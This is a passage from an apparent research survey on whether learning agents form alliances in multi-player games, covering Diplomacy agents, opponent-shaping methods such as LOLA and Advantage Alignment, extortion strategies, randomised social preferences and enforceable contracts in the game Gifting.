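The new agents played much better than DipNet. One copy of the strongest version scored 19.4% against six copies of the imitation agent, while a single imitation agent scored 0.8% against six copies of the strongest version.

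Compared with the imitation agent, these agents supported other players' defence less often but their moves more often, so they had not simply stopped cooperating. Helping another player attack is closer to an alliance in the sense used here, since the gain usually comes at a third player's expense.

An A2C agent, by contrast, attempted both kinds of support less often, though a higher proportion succeeded. This may not contradict DipNet's result, because the two teams measured support differently. Anthony and colleagues counted support for others as a share of all actions, whereas the DipNet figures are shares of support orders. An agent that gave less support of every kind could score lower on the first measure and higher on the second. Anthony and colleagues also counted a support as successful if the other player made the matching order, whether or not the support affected the outcome.

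They also looked at peace between players whose units were close enough to fight. Peace became rarer with both best response policy iteration and A2C. With best response policy iteration, whether two players fought in one turn still predicted whether they would fight in the next about as well as before, but with A2C this link weakened. The A2C result is the best evidence that naive learning undermined lasting cooperation in Diplomacy, although peace alone doesn't prove that two players are allies.

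### Why one-against-six tests need both directions

Most comparisons of Diplomacy agents put one copy of agent A in a game with six copies of agent B. If the two play and cooperate equally well, A's score should average 14.3%. This test measures only how A does as a newcomer in a group of Bs, so researchers also have to test one B with six As.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, a strong agent for such tests. SearchBot combines a network that imitates people with a search at each turn. The search looks for an equilibrium among the most likely actions of all seven players, assuming that everyone will play like the imitation network afterwards. In 116 anonymous games with people on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot's average score was 26.6%. Two leading human players, each playing alone against six copies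 of SearchBot, averaged 5.7%, compared with 39.1% against six copies of DipNet.

The next table includes results for SearchBot and for DORA, an agent that learned without any human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built DORA and ran all the tests in the table for *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021).

| Agent A | Agent B | One A among six Bs | One B among six As |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
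| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DORA's method with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA's method with a human start | DORA | 3.2% | 2.2% |

SearchBot is clearly better than DipNet, since it does well among DipNets and DipNet does badly among SearchBots. But DORA and SearchBot each score below an equal share when alone among copies of the other. DORA scores 11.0%, which by itself would suggest that it is slightly worse than SearchBot, while SearchBot scores 1.1%, which by itself would suggest that DORA is vastly superior.

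Even both directions together don't measure skill alone, because the six copies can act as a bloc. Anthony and colleagues note that agents could all play a fixed sequence of moves and unite against anyone who departed from it. Such agents would be hard to exploit without being good at the game. Filling every seat with a randomly chosen agent better shows how an agent copes with varied co-players.

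### DORA with two players and with seven

DORA is not a naive learner. At each turn, it considers a limited set of actions for every player and estimates each player's payoff from every combination. It then uses a no-regret algorithm to approximate an equilibrium among those actions, and trains its networks to predict the equilibrium and its payoffs. It also searches for overlooked actions by making small changes to promising ones.

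Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and the same rules. In 26 games against top human players, DORA averaged 78% after a statistical correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand. DORA was not playing a true equilibrium, since another program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of their games. But strong players who met it for a few games couldn't find its weaknesses.

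With seven players, the same method produced agents that scored only 3% to 8% when they played alone among copies of an agent from another training run. The extra players are a likely explanation, since separately computed equilibrium strategies may not fit together when there are more than two players, although self-play had no comparable trouble with six-player poker. The enormous number of possible actions can't explain the result, because the two-player variant has the same difficulty.

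### Refusing to cooperate and failing to coordinate

Bakhtin and colleagues think that separate runs of DORA settled on different equilibria. Players who ally against a third have to agree on who attacks, who supports and where. An order and its support have to match exactly, so each way of dividing these roles can be stable. An agent that learned one division of roles does badly among agents that learned another.

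Suppose an attack by players A and B succeeds if one attacks and the other supports, but fails if both choose the same role. Agents that train together can settle on either A or B as the attacker and succeed every time. If two groups train separately and each settles on an attacker at random, agents from different groups will coordinate successfully half the time. If a plan depends on five independent choices of this kind, the chance that they agree on all five is 1 in 32.

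Failing to coordinate with unfamiliar agents is different from the failure in Gifting, where agents learned not to help even their usual co-players. Cooperation with copies and with strangers therefore needs separate tests. DipNet's useful support declined in games among copies, which fits a failure to cooperate. DORA's poor results with agents from another run fit a failure to coordinate, but they don't prove it, because the team did not report how often DORA agents supported one another.

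Agents can also do badly against strangers when there is nothing to cooperate on. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two agents trained against each other in a competitive two-player game with a policy gradient method. The agent under test won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random after 8,000 episodes of training, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the collapse didn't show up there. Each agent had specialised in countering the other. Part of DORA's trouble with strangers could have the same cause.

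Separate training doesn't always have this effect. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate self-play runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with agents from their own. Perhaps roads and lanes settle many of the choices that would otherwise require a convention.

Experiments with best response policy iteration had already suggested that Diplomacy agents do worse among humanlike players when they depart from human habits. When Anthony and colleagues drew candidate actions only from the network that imitated people, the resulting agents averaged 25.5% among six DipNets, which also play like people, but 9.3% among the team's other new agents. When they drew candidates only from the latest network, the average fell to 13.7% among the DipNets and rose to 14.4% among the new agents.

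### Keeping self-play close to human play

DORA's method did much better when it started from human play. A single agent trained this way, with the human-trained network still used to propose actions during training, averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots, compared with 11.0% for DORA. But starting from human play doesn't by itself stop agents from drifting away from human habits as training continues.

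Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for departing from human play at every turn of training. Let τ(a) be the probability that a network trained on human games gives to action a, and Q(a) the payoff that the agent expects from it. When the search has run for long enough, the agent chooses a with a probability proportional to

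τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, but the second is worth 0.02 more. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the second action 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 almost always. If the two actions are equally good, the agent chooses them as often as people do, whatever λ is. The penalty therefore influences the agent most when several arrangements would work equally well and the players only need to agree on one.

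During its search, the agent models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits. It chooses its own action with a small λ, so it plays for payoff while modeling the others as more human-like. The team trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with different ranges of λ. To test them, it ran games that filled each of the other seats with an agent drawn at random from a varied group.

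| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout | 28% |
| DORA's method, limited drift | Human start, human-trained network proposes actions | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to a fixed imitation of people | 18% |
| DORA's method, free drift | Human start only | 15% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

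All six agents had the same network architecture. The scores rose with the influence of human play during training, and the human start alone added only two percentage points to DORA's score.

The team also ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one anonymous agent, and four agents played 50 games each. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by result to give them less reason to collude. Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, Diplodocus-Low 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%. Among the 43 players, human or AI, who played at least five games, the agents ranked first, third, sixth and 32nd.

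The standard errors for the top three agents were about 4 percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the results do not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people or clearly separate it from BRBot. But both versions of Diplodocus were well ahead of DORA. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as both the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

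BRBot's result resembles that of a learner in Gifting whose partner already returned gifts. BRBot trained with co-players that followed a fixed, human-like strategy, and it learned to do well with people. In both cases, the learner adapted to useful behaviour that its co-players already had. Diplodocus went further by improving its model of the other players during self-play, but it too relied on conventions that people had developed. Its success doesn't show that agents can create such conventions on their own and then share them with strangers.

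### More recent Diplomacy agents

Newer work still relies on human play. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to choose orders for one unit at a time. Its training data came from games played by DipNet, with action values from a search that stayed close to DipNet's human-like play. In a mixed group of agents playing without messages, DipLLM scored 23.0%. Cicero, an earlier Meta agent built for Diplomacy with messages, scored 20.8%, and DORA scored 5.7%. None of the agents searched during these games.

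DipLLM did not learn by self-play, which Xu and colleagues propose as a future step. Their proof that the training target leads to an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games. They cite the DORA and Diplodocus papers as evidence that such theory carries over well to seven-player games. Those papers show that equilibrium search can produce strong agents in the full game, but also that it can produce agents that do badly with unfamiliar players.

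*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose language models one at a time, always as France among six copies of the same smaller model. When players could not exchange messages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2. When they could, the gap was 0.65 points and not statistically significant. These results may depend on how well each model happened to fit in with the smaller model, since the paper tested no other co-player and did not test the reverse setup, with one copy of the smaller model among six copies of the model being tested.

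### So Long Sucker

In 1950, the game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed So Long Sucker, a game in which players need each other's help and have good reason to betray each other. Four players each start with chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player puts a chip on a pile and, within certain limits, chooses who plays next. When two chips of the same colour land on top of each other, the player of that colour captures the pile and has to discard at least one chip from it. A player who has no chips left on their turn drops out unless another player donates one. The last player left wins.

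Players in *So Long Sucker* may make deals, but nothing enforces them. De Carufel and Jerade (2024) explain that the only way to guarantee a capture is to make a deal with another player. In their example, Yellow is running out of chips. Red asks Yellow to play a blue chip on an empty pile and pass the turn to Red, which lets Red capture another pile. In return, Red promises Yellow the yellow chip from that pile. Red could keep the chip after the capture, so Yellow faces the same risk as the first giver in Gifting.

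Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents on a simplified version of the game without deals or donations. They used three kinds of deep Q-network, each shared by all four players. After about 2,000 games, the agents earned roughly half of the maximum reward, well above random play.

That reward had little to do with winning, since the published formula has no term for who wins. An agent earned up to 5 points for a legal move, with fewer points for later moves, and lost 5 for an illegal one. Under this formula, an agent that made no illegal moves in a 61-step game would earn about 190 points. The best type of agent averaged 108 points in games of that length, so it probably still made around ten illegal moves per game.

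Every player earned points for legal moves regardless of who won, so the agents had no incentive to form or betray alliances. Sharan and Adak write that their agents struggled with coalition dynamics, but they report no measure of coalitions. To test whether naive learners form alliances in this game, researchers would have to reward the winner and record how often players set up captures for each other or pass each other the turn, and whether the recipients reciprocate.

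## Can a different learner or different training partners produce cooperation?

Naive learners fail to form alliances because each one ignores how its behaviour changes what the others learn. Some researchers have changed the learning rule to account for this influence. Others have kept ordinary reinforcement learning and changed the agents' co-players or rewards during training. Both approaches have produced cooperation, though mostly between two players who can gain together without taking anything from a third.

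### Looking one update ahead

Opponent shaping began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues proposed as an alternative to naive learning. A LOLA learner adds the term derived earlier to its naive slope to account for its effect on the co-player's next update, which has step size η. That term favours the alliance in Matching, where players defect out of fear, and defection in Odd One Out, where they defect out of greed. So when players cannot respond to past moves, looking one update ahead can prevent defection driven by fear but reinforces defection driven by greed.

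Even in Matching, LOLA sustains the alliance only if both A and B use it. Suppose C always plays 0, A and B both start by cooperating with probability 0.9, and all step sizes are 0.3. Two naive learners stop cooperating after 25 updates, while two LOLA learners reach certain cooperation after 13. If only A uses LOLA, A's probability of cooperating rises to 0.91 and then falls, and the alliance collapses. B's naive slope is never positive in this game, so A can slow the fall in B's probability of cooperating but cannot reverse it. The result also depends on the starting point, since two LOLA learners that start at 0.5 move towards the alliance only if η is above 1.5, five times the value used here.

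In Odd One Out, two LOLA learners that start out cooperating with probability 0.5 always defect after five updates, when naive learners would still cooperate with probability 0.16. If only A uses LOLA, A also always defects after five updates, but B's probability of cooperating stays at 0.26 from then on. A then averages 0.26 per round, less than the 0.33 it started with. B gets nothing, and C collects the other 0.74 without having learned anything.

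*COLA* (2022) calls LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" because each learner assumes that its co-player is naive and will not try to shape it in return. In Odd One Out, this mistake leads each player to defect sooner in order to keep the other cooperating, and because both do this, neither keeps the other cooperating.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the calculation works for anything about the co-player that changes smoothly in response to the agent's behaviour, not just the co-player's policy parameters. The paper's method tracks the co-player's beliefs, which take fewer numbers to describe than a neural network and follow a known updating rule.

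### Shaping with memory

LOLA does better when players remember the previous round. A's policy then has a separate probability of cooperating for each outcome of that round, so A can cooperate more after B has cooperated and less after B has defected. B then gets more reward by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate more.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation. Naive learners had ended up close to −2, the payoff for mutual defection. The LOLA learners followed tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. When a LOLA learner was paired with a naive one, it averaged −1.28 and its partner averaged −1.54. Both did better than learners in a naive pair, so either player in a naive pair would have gained by switching to LOLA.

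Foerster and colleagues also tested whether players would gain by looking further ahead. A learner that assumed its co-player was using LOLA averaged −1.17 against a LOLA learner, worse than the −1.04 that two LOLA learners averaged in the same tests. The tests showed no sign that players would keep trying to look further ahead than each other, at least among learners that follow gradients.

LOLA's main practical weakness is that it needs the co-player's policy parameters. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins of two colours, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters picked their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60%.

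Tit-for-tat could also help in the three-player games. Suppose A and B play Odd One Out repeatedly, each copying the other's last action, and happen to start with different actions. They then swap actions each round and always differ, so C never wins. If C keeps playing 0, A and B take turns winning and average 1/2 each, and neither can gain by breaking the pattern. With memory, A and B can therefore form an alliance that C cannot undermine by learning, although C can decide which of them wins each round. LOLA's tests had only two players, so they don't show whether it would find this pattern.

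### Learning how to shape

LOLA looks only one update ahead, but a co-player may need many updates before it starts to cooperate. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* addressed this by having an agent, the shaper, learn by trial and error how to influence its co-player. The shaper plays a long series of episodes with a co-player that updates after each one, and it learns to maximize its total reward over the series. It can therefore learn to give up reward in early episodes to gain more later, without calculating how the co-player learns.

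The original method used one agent to play the game and a second to choose that agent's policy between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced a simpler version, Shaper, and extended shaping to long games in which cooperating takes a sequence of actions. Shaper is a single recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes, so it can track how the co-player changes.

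*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapted this idea to language models, using the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The shaper received a running count of past outcomes as text. It played five episodes of 20 rounds in each series, and its co-player, another copy of the model, updated after every episode. The shaper updated only at the end of the series. After training, the pairs averaged the following payoffs per round:

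| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Stag Hunt, the shaper led both players to the better equilibrium, which naive pairs missed in 90% of runs. In the other games, it used the same ability to exploit its co-player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it cooperated for a while to keep its co-player cooperating, then gradually stopped. An ordinary learner that received a summary of past play did not achieve the same effect, so the shaper's additional information doesn't explain the result.

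In these methods, the shaper's network both plays the game and determines how to adapt, and researchers usually have to retrain it for each new game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs. Its method, DUOS, trains one network as a learning rule. After each match, this network takes both players' actions and its own agent's rewards as input and adjusts the agent's policy. It has no access to the co-player's parameters, learning rule or rewards.

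DUOS learned this rule over many simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. In 40% of the lifetimes the co-player was a copy using the same rule, in another 40% it was a naive learner, and in the rest it nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. The team then trained opponents to beat the rule and added them to the training co-players. In tournaments against established shaping methods, some of which had access to their opponents' policies or parameters, DUOS had the highest average score across five two-player games. It also did best when paired with itself.

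The training setup partly explains that last result. When DUOS met a copy of itself, each agent was credited with the average of their two payoffs, which rewards cooperation between copies. In a two-player zero-sum game, that average is always zero. Lee and colleagues note that the rule therefore learns nothing from self-play in Matching Pennies, and the same would happen in a three-player zero-sum game if all players shared credit equally.

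### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to shape a co-player. Policy gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the player's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage at time t with

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

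where the sum runs over all earlier times k, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket measures how well things have gone for player 1 so far, with more weight on recent events. If they have gone well, player 1 learns to favour actions that help player 2. If they have gone badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt player 2.

For example, suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, and that βγ is 0.5. If the bracket is 2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the action becomes more likely. If the bracket is −2, the modified advantage is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the action becomes less likely. Training with the modified advantage produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

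The derivation assumes that the co-player chooses an action more often when it expects more reward from it. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA multiplies the players' advantages in a similar way, under certain conditions on how the policies are parameterised. The bracket is empty in the first round, so in a game played only once, Advantage Alignment is the same as naive learning.

In a negotiation game, Advantage Alignment worked differently from simply rewarding agents for each other's success. Two players divided items that they valued differently. Agents trained on their own reward each claimed everything and did poorly. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a player that always claimed everything.

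LOLA is impractical for large language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore used Advantage Alignment to train language models, which had become greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested it on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which let the players exchange messages. The models, trained partly against earlier versions of themselves, reached higher joint payoffs in all three games and resisted greedy co-players.

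Piche and colleagues then froze a trained model and let a naive learner train against it. The learner found no way to exploit the model and moved towards cooperation. Training the model requires access to its co-player's advantages, so developers need control of both players, or at least a good estimate of the co-player's rewards. Once trained, the model needs only its own observations.

### Cooperation from varied partners

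Weis and colleagues produced cooperation without adding a special term to the learning rule. Their A2C agents learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when half their games were against random fixed strategies, but defected when the team removed those strategies or gave the agents their co-player's identity.

Each fixed strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learners were recurrent networks that could remember the whole game. A second algorithm produced the same main results. In it, a network predicts how the game will continue, and the agent favours actions that do well in simulations of the next 15 rounds.

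The explanation depends on extortion, an idea that William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced in 2012. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the co-player's best response but keeps most of the benefit for itself. In Weis and colleagues' game, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Consider a player that cooperates with these probabilities:

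| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the co-player defected | 0.3 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, the extorter earns three times as much as its co-player, whatever the co-player does. If the co-player always defects, both average 0. If it always cooperates, it averages 0.43 and the extorter averages 1.29. A co-player that adapts to maximize its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate on unfair terms.

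Two players that both use this strategy earn nothing, because each can earn three times as much as the other only if both earn 0. Each would gain by giving in. If both keep learning, each can pressure the other into cooperating more.

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out, within a single game, how its co-player behaved and to switch to a good response. Its weights stayed fixed during the game, so the adaptation took place entirely in its memory.
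2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With A2C, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation.
3. They paired two extorters and let both continue learning. Both became more cooperative, within games and from one game to the next.

Training with mixed partners combines these stages. Playing against fixed strategies keeps the agents adaptable, which lets other learners pressure them. Early in training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later on.

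The last stage was less reliable with A2C than with the other algorithm. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The A2C agents did reach cooperation in the full mixed training.

### The cost of being adaptable

In this account, agents cooperate because they can be extorted. An agent that has to adapt to its co-players is therefore also vulnerable to a purely exploitative one.

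In the language model experiments, the naive model did much worse by adapting to its opponent than it would have by ignoring it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned 0.10 per round against a shaper, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1.00. In Matching Pennies, a two-player zero-sum game, it lost nearly every round, but could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by flipping a coin.

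Always defecting prevents extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also rules out mutual cooperation, so refusing to adapt isn't a general solution. Piche and colleagues' frozen model suggests a better compromise. It responds to what its co-player does during a game, including by punishing greed, but the co-player cannot change the model's policy from one game to the next. However, such a model cannot adjust to a partner whose conventions it did not encounter in training.

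When there is a third player, an ally on unfair terms can threaten to side with that player, which limits how much an extorter can demand. But the extorter can make the same threat. Weis and colleagues' experiments had only two players, so they don't show whether mutual pressure would still lead to cooperation when either side can leave.

### More than two players

The games described so far had two players, and all except Matching Pennies were general-sum, meaning the total payoff can change. Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the group takes too many. In the tests, five copies of a trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that overharvested. The best Advantage Alignment agent from ten training runs scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, against at most 0.94 for the other methods.

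*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. With five companies and three investors, it produced more total wealth than ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the ordinary learners received a bonus for supporting climate action. It still worked with up to ten agents, whereas agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did badly once there were more than two companies and two investors. The team first had to make climate risk 70 times more responsive to spending, because the original simulation was not a social dilemma in practice.

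For more than two players, the modified advantage of player i adds up the advantages of all the co-players:

Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Pᵢ(t) · Σ Aⱼ(t), summed over every j other than i

where Pᵢ(t) is the discounted total of player i's own past advantages. This works if the whole group can gain together. But in a zero-sum game, all the players' advantages at any moment add up to zero, so the co-players' advantages add up to −Aᵢ(t). The formula then becomes

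Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) · [1 − βγ · Pᵢ(t)]

The method now only rescales the player's own advantage, so it gives A no reason to prefer helping B to helping C. If A's past advantages are large enough, the bracketed term turns negative and A learns to avoid actions that benefit itself. For the method to encourage an alliance, A would have to count only B's advantages, and somebody would first have to choose B as the ally.

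In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), agents instead update their estimates only when they have all chosen the same action, so they learn which action would be best if everyone took it. The agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and managed a simulated fishery sustainably with up to 200 agents, but this method also offers no protection against a defector.

In Matching or Odd One Out, three such agents would learn nothing useful, because each gets 1/3 whichever action they all choose. If the rule applied only to A and B while C always played 0, A and B would learn to cooperate in both games, since acting alike gets them 1/2 instead of 1/3 in Matching and 1/3 instead of 0 in Odd One Out. But applying the rule would again require knowing in advance who the allies were. The rule would also miss the better alliance in Odd One Out, which requires A and B to choose different actions.

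Several shapers can learn to act together against naive co-players. *Leading the Pack* (2023) trained groups of shapers in many-player games. In Snowdrift, where only one player has to do the work that benefits everyone, having more shapers made it easier for them to coordinate on which naive learner to exploit. This resembles an alliance because the shapers gained at another player's expense, but the naive learner had no comparable ability to shape them.

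In the many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when there were more. In Stag Hunt, where cooperation needs a majority, adding shapers did not increase welfare. Both results concern total welfare, which cannot change in a zero-sum game.

### Random loyalties in training

Baker's method, randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), gives agents practice in forming pairs within a larger group. It randomly divides the agents into groups at the start of each training episode. Agents in the same group share rewards in random proportions, so an agent's reward may depend heavily on one co-player's reward and not at all on another's. With three agents, the possible divisions are one group of three, a pair and a single agent, or three single agents, all equally likely.

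Each agent receives only noisy information about who shares rewards with whom, and the amount of noise varies by agent. An agent often cannot tell whether a co-player is a friend, so it has to judge by the co-player's behaviour. In the tests, each agent received only its own reward and was accurately told that nobody was sharing, which made the game the same one in which purely selfish training had failed.

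In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the selfish agents always defected, RUSP agents cooperated with each other and punished a player that always defected. When all agents received the same noisy information instead of uneven information, they went back to constant defection. Letting agents sometimes play against earlier versions of their co-players also made reciprocity much more stable.

Some agents also learned to use reputation. In a version with three agents, two played in each round while the third watched. RUSP agents were more likely to defect against a player they had seen always defect than against one they had seen always cooperate, even though they had never played either. Selfish agents never learned this. RUSP agents were less reliable at remembering a cooperative partner over several rounds, but in the best runs they still cooperated up to 60% more with that partner than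 with a constant defector.

Prisoner's Buddy tested whether agents could form lasting pairs. Unlike the selfish agents, RUSP agents formed pairs, which often lasted for most of the game even though members could gain by leaving. For example, if Alice drops Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 3 in that round instead of 2, and Bob loses 2. The game did help the agents find partners by giving them four unscored steps before each scored round.

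Oasis is closer than Prisoner's Buddy to the alliances that Hughes and colleagues studied, because a pair in Prisoner's Buddy doesn't need to harm anyone. In Oasis, three agents compete for food, and there is only enough for two. Each agent loses one unit of health per step, and an attack takes five units from its target. An agent that dies loses 100 points and stays out of play for 100 steps.

Agents trained selfishly had died about equally often. With RUSP, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, while total deaths fell and the average reward rose. Baker concluded that two agents had learned to work together and mostly keep the third away from the food. This is the clearest case in this section of two learners allying against a third.

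The alliance took millions of training episodes to form, and agents assigned to permanent teams controlled the food more consistently. Sharing rewards during training had given the agents a direct incentive to help one another, which naive learners lack. Baker did not report whether the pairs would survive if the agents continued to train on their own rewards alone.

Oasis also isn't zero-sum. Fighting over the food hurts all three agents, so some of the improvement could come from learning to avoid pointless fights. RUSP sometimes gives two of the three agents a shared interest against the other, so it would be a natural method to try in Gifting, where the total payoff is fixed. But Baker tested it only in games where the total payoff could grow.

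## Do contracts make alliances possible?

Baker's method gave agents a stake in each other's rewards during training. Hughes and colleagues left the learning rule unchanged and let their A2C agents make promises that the environment enforces.

### Signing a binding contract

At every step of the game, each player can also propose a contract. The contract names a partner, an action for that partner and an action the player promises to take. If two players propose the same contract, it becomes binding, and the environment allows them to take only the promised actions.

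Each agent sees the offers from the previous step. Its neural network has one output for moves and another for offers, and A2C trains both using only the reward from the game. Agents get no bonus for signing contracts, so they have to learn for themselves that doing so is useful.

The one-chip version of Gifting shows why a naive learner can discover this. Suppose C discards, and A and B also discard unless they have a contract to exchange chips. If A offers that contract with probability x and B with probability y, then

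V_A = 1/3 + xy/6, with slope y/6 in x

Without contracts, A's slope for giving was positive only while B returned more than two thirds of the gifts, and B kept learning to return fewer. With contracts, the slope is positive whenever B makes any offers, because A loses nothing if B doesn't match its offer, and B can't betray A if it does. If both start at 0.5 with a step size of 0.3, then after 15 updates they always sign.

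But agreement is rare at first. If an offer can name any of the three moves for each side, a player can offer one of 18 contracts or none. Two players who choose at random agree on a contract in 2.5% of steps.

### Contracts in Gifting

Hughes and colleagues first trained three agents together, only two of which could sign contracts. Those two learned to exchange chips and consistently reached a two-way draw, worth 1/2 each, while the third agent got nothing. In the same game without contracts, the three agents had each received 1/3.

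When all three players could sign contracts, they discarded fewer chips and signed more contracts as training went on. They also competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated throughout training. This makes sense because A gets 1/2 from a draw with either B or C, so a player who is left out can offer A the same terms as A's current partner, and A has no reason to refuse.

In 50 games played after training, players who signed more gifting contracts collected significantly more chips. This is weaker evidence than the games with two signers, because a gifting contract delivers a chip to each signer almost by definition.

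Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips, which is zero without contracts and rises once agents can sign them, to a country's economic output. They warn that this is only a toy model. The comparison is also limited by the game's rules, because more chips change hands but the prize stays at 1. Three agents with contracts therefore still average 1/3 each, and contracts benefit the agents who have them only when another agent does not.

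### Penalties instead of force

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes hard commitment devices, which remove options, from soft ones, which change the incentives for choosing them. Blocking an agent's actions is a hard device. Hughes and colleagues consider it heavy-handed, so they also tested a soft one, modelled on contract law. After signing, an agent had six steps to take the promised action. If it failed, it lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize. Either way, it could then sign a new contract.

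In the one-chip game, with C discarding, a signed contract to exchange chips changes the payoffs as follows:

| What A and B do | Without a contract | With a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A gives, B does not | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Neither gives | 1/3, 1/3 | −2/3, −2/3 |

Once both have signed, giving is better whatever the partner does, so neither greed nor fear is a reason to break the contract. But signing is now risky. If A keeps its promises and B keeps its own with probability k, A averages k/2 by signing and 1/3 by not signing, so signing is better for A only if B keeps its promises more than two thirds of the time.

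Untrained agents are less reliable than that. Each player gets two turns in six steps, so a player that picks one of three moves at random has a 4/9 chance of never making the promised move and breaking the contract. It loses 0.44 points per contract in penalties on average, far more than the 1/6 that an alliance could add to an equal share. Agents therefore learn early on not to sign contracts and stop offering them. By the time they play well enough to keep a promise, they no longer sign contracts, so they cannot learn that signing has become worthwhile.

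Hughes and colleagues solved this by forcing agents to offer some contracts during training. At each step, the environment looked for two agents without a current contract, picked a random contract between them, and made each of them offer it with a probability of at least 0.5. So agents kept gaining experience with contracts while their play improved. They measured results in separate games without forced offers.

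The agents first learned to discard and signed contracts in which both promised not to give. Players who discard anyway can easily keep such contracts. Later the agents discovered contracts to exchange chips, and pairs began to compete for two-way draws. They still gave fewer chips than agents with binding contracts. Hughes and colleagues think this is because agents sometimes broke their promises, which left some of the original greed and fear in place.

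### Does enforcement assume away the problem?

Alliances are hard to form because each partner has to trust the other. If the environment prevents cheating or penalizes it heavily, the agents don't need trust, so their success cannot explain how trust arises. Hughes and colleagues accept this, writing that binding agreements covering all eventualities "trivialize trust". They leave open how a system of contracts might emerge and persist among learners when nobody imposes enforcement.

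The experiment still indicates that the agents originally failed because they had no way to rely on each other's promises. The test with the copying bot had already shown that such agents can learn a beneficial exchange, and once they could commit, they also found partners and suitable terms by themselves.

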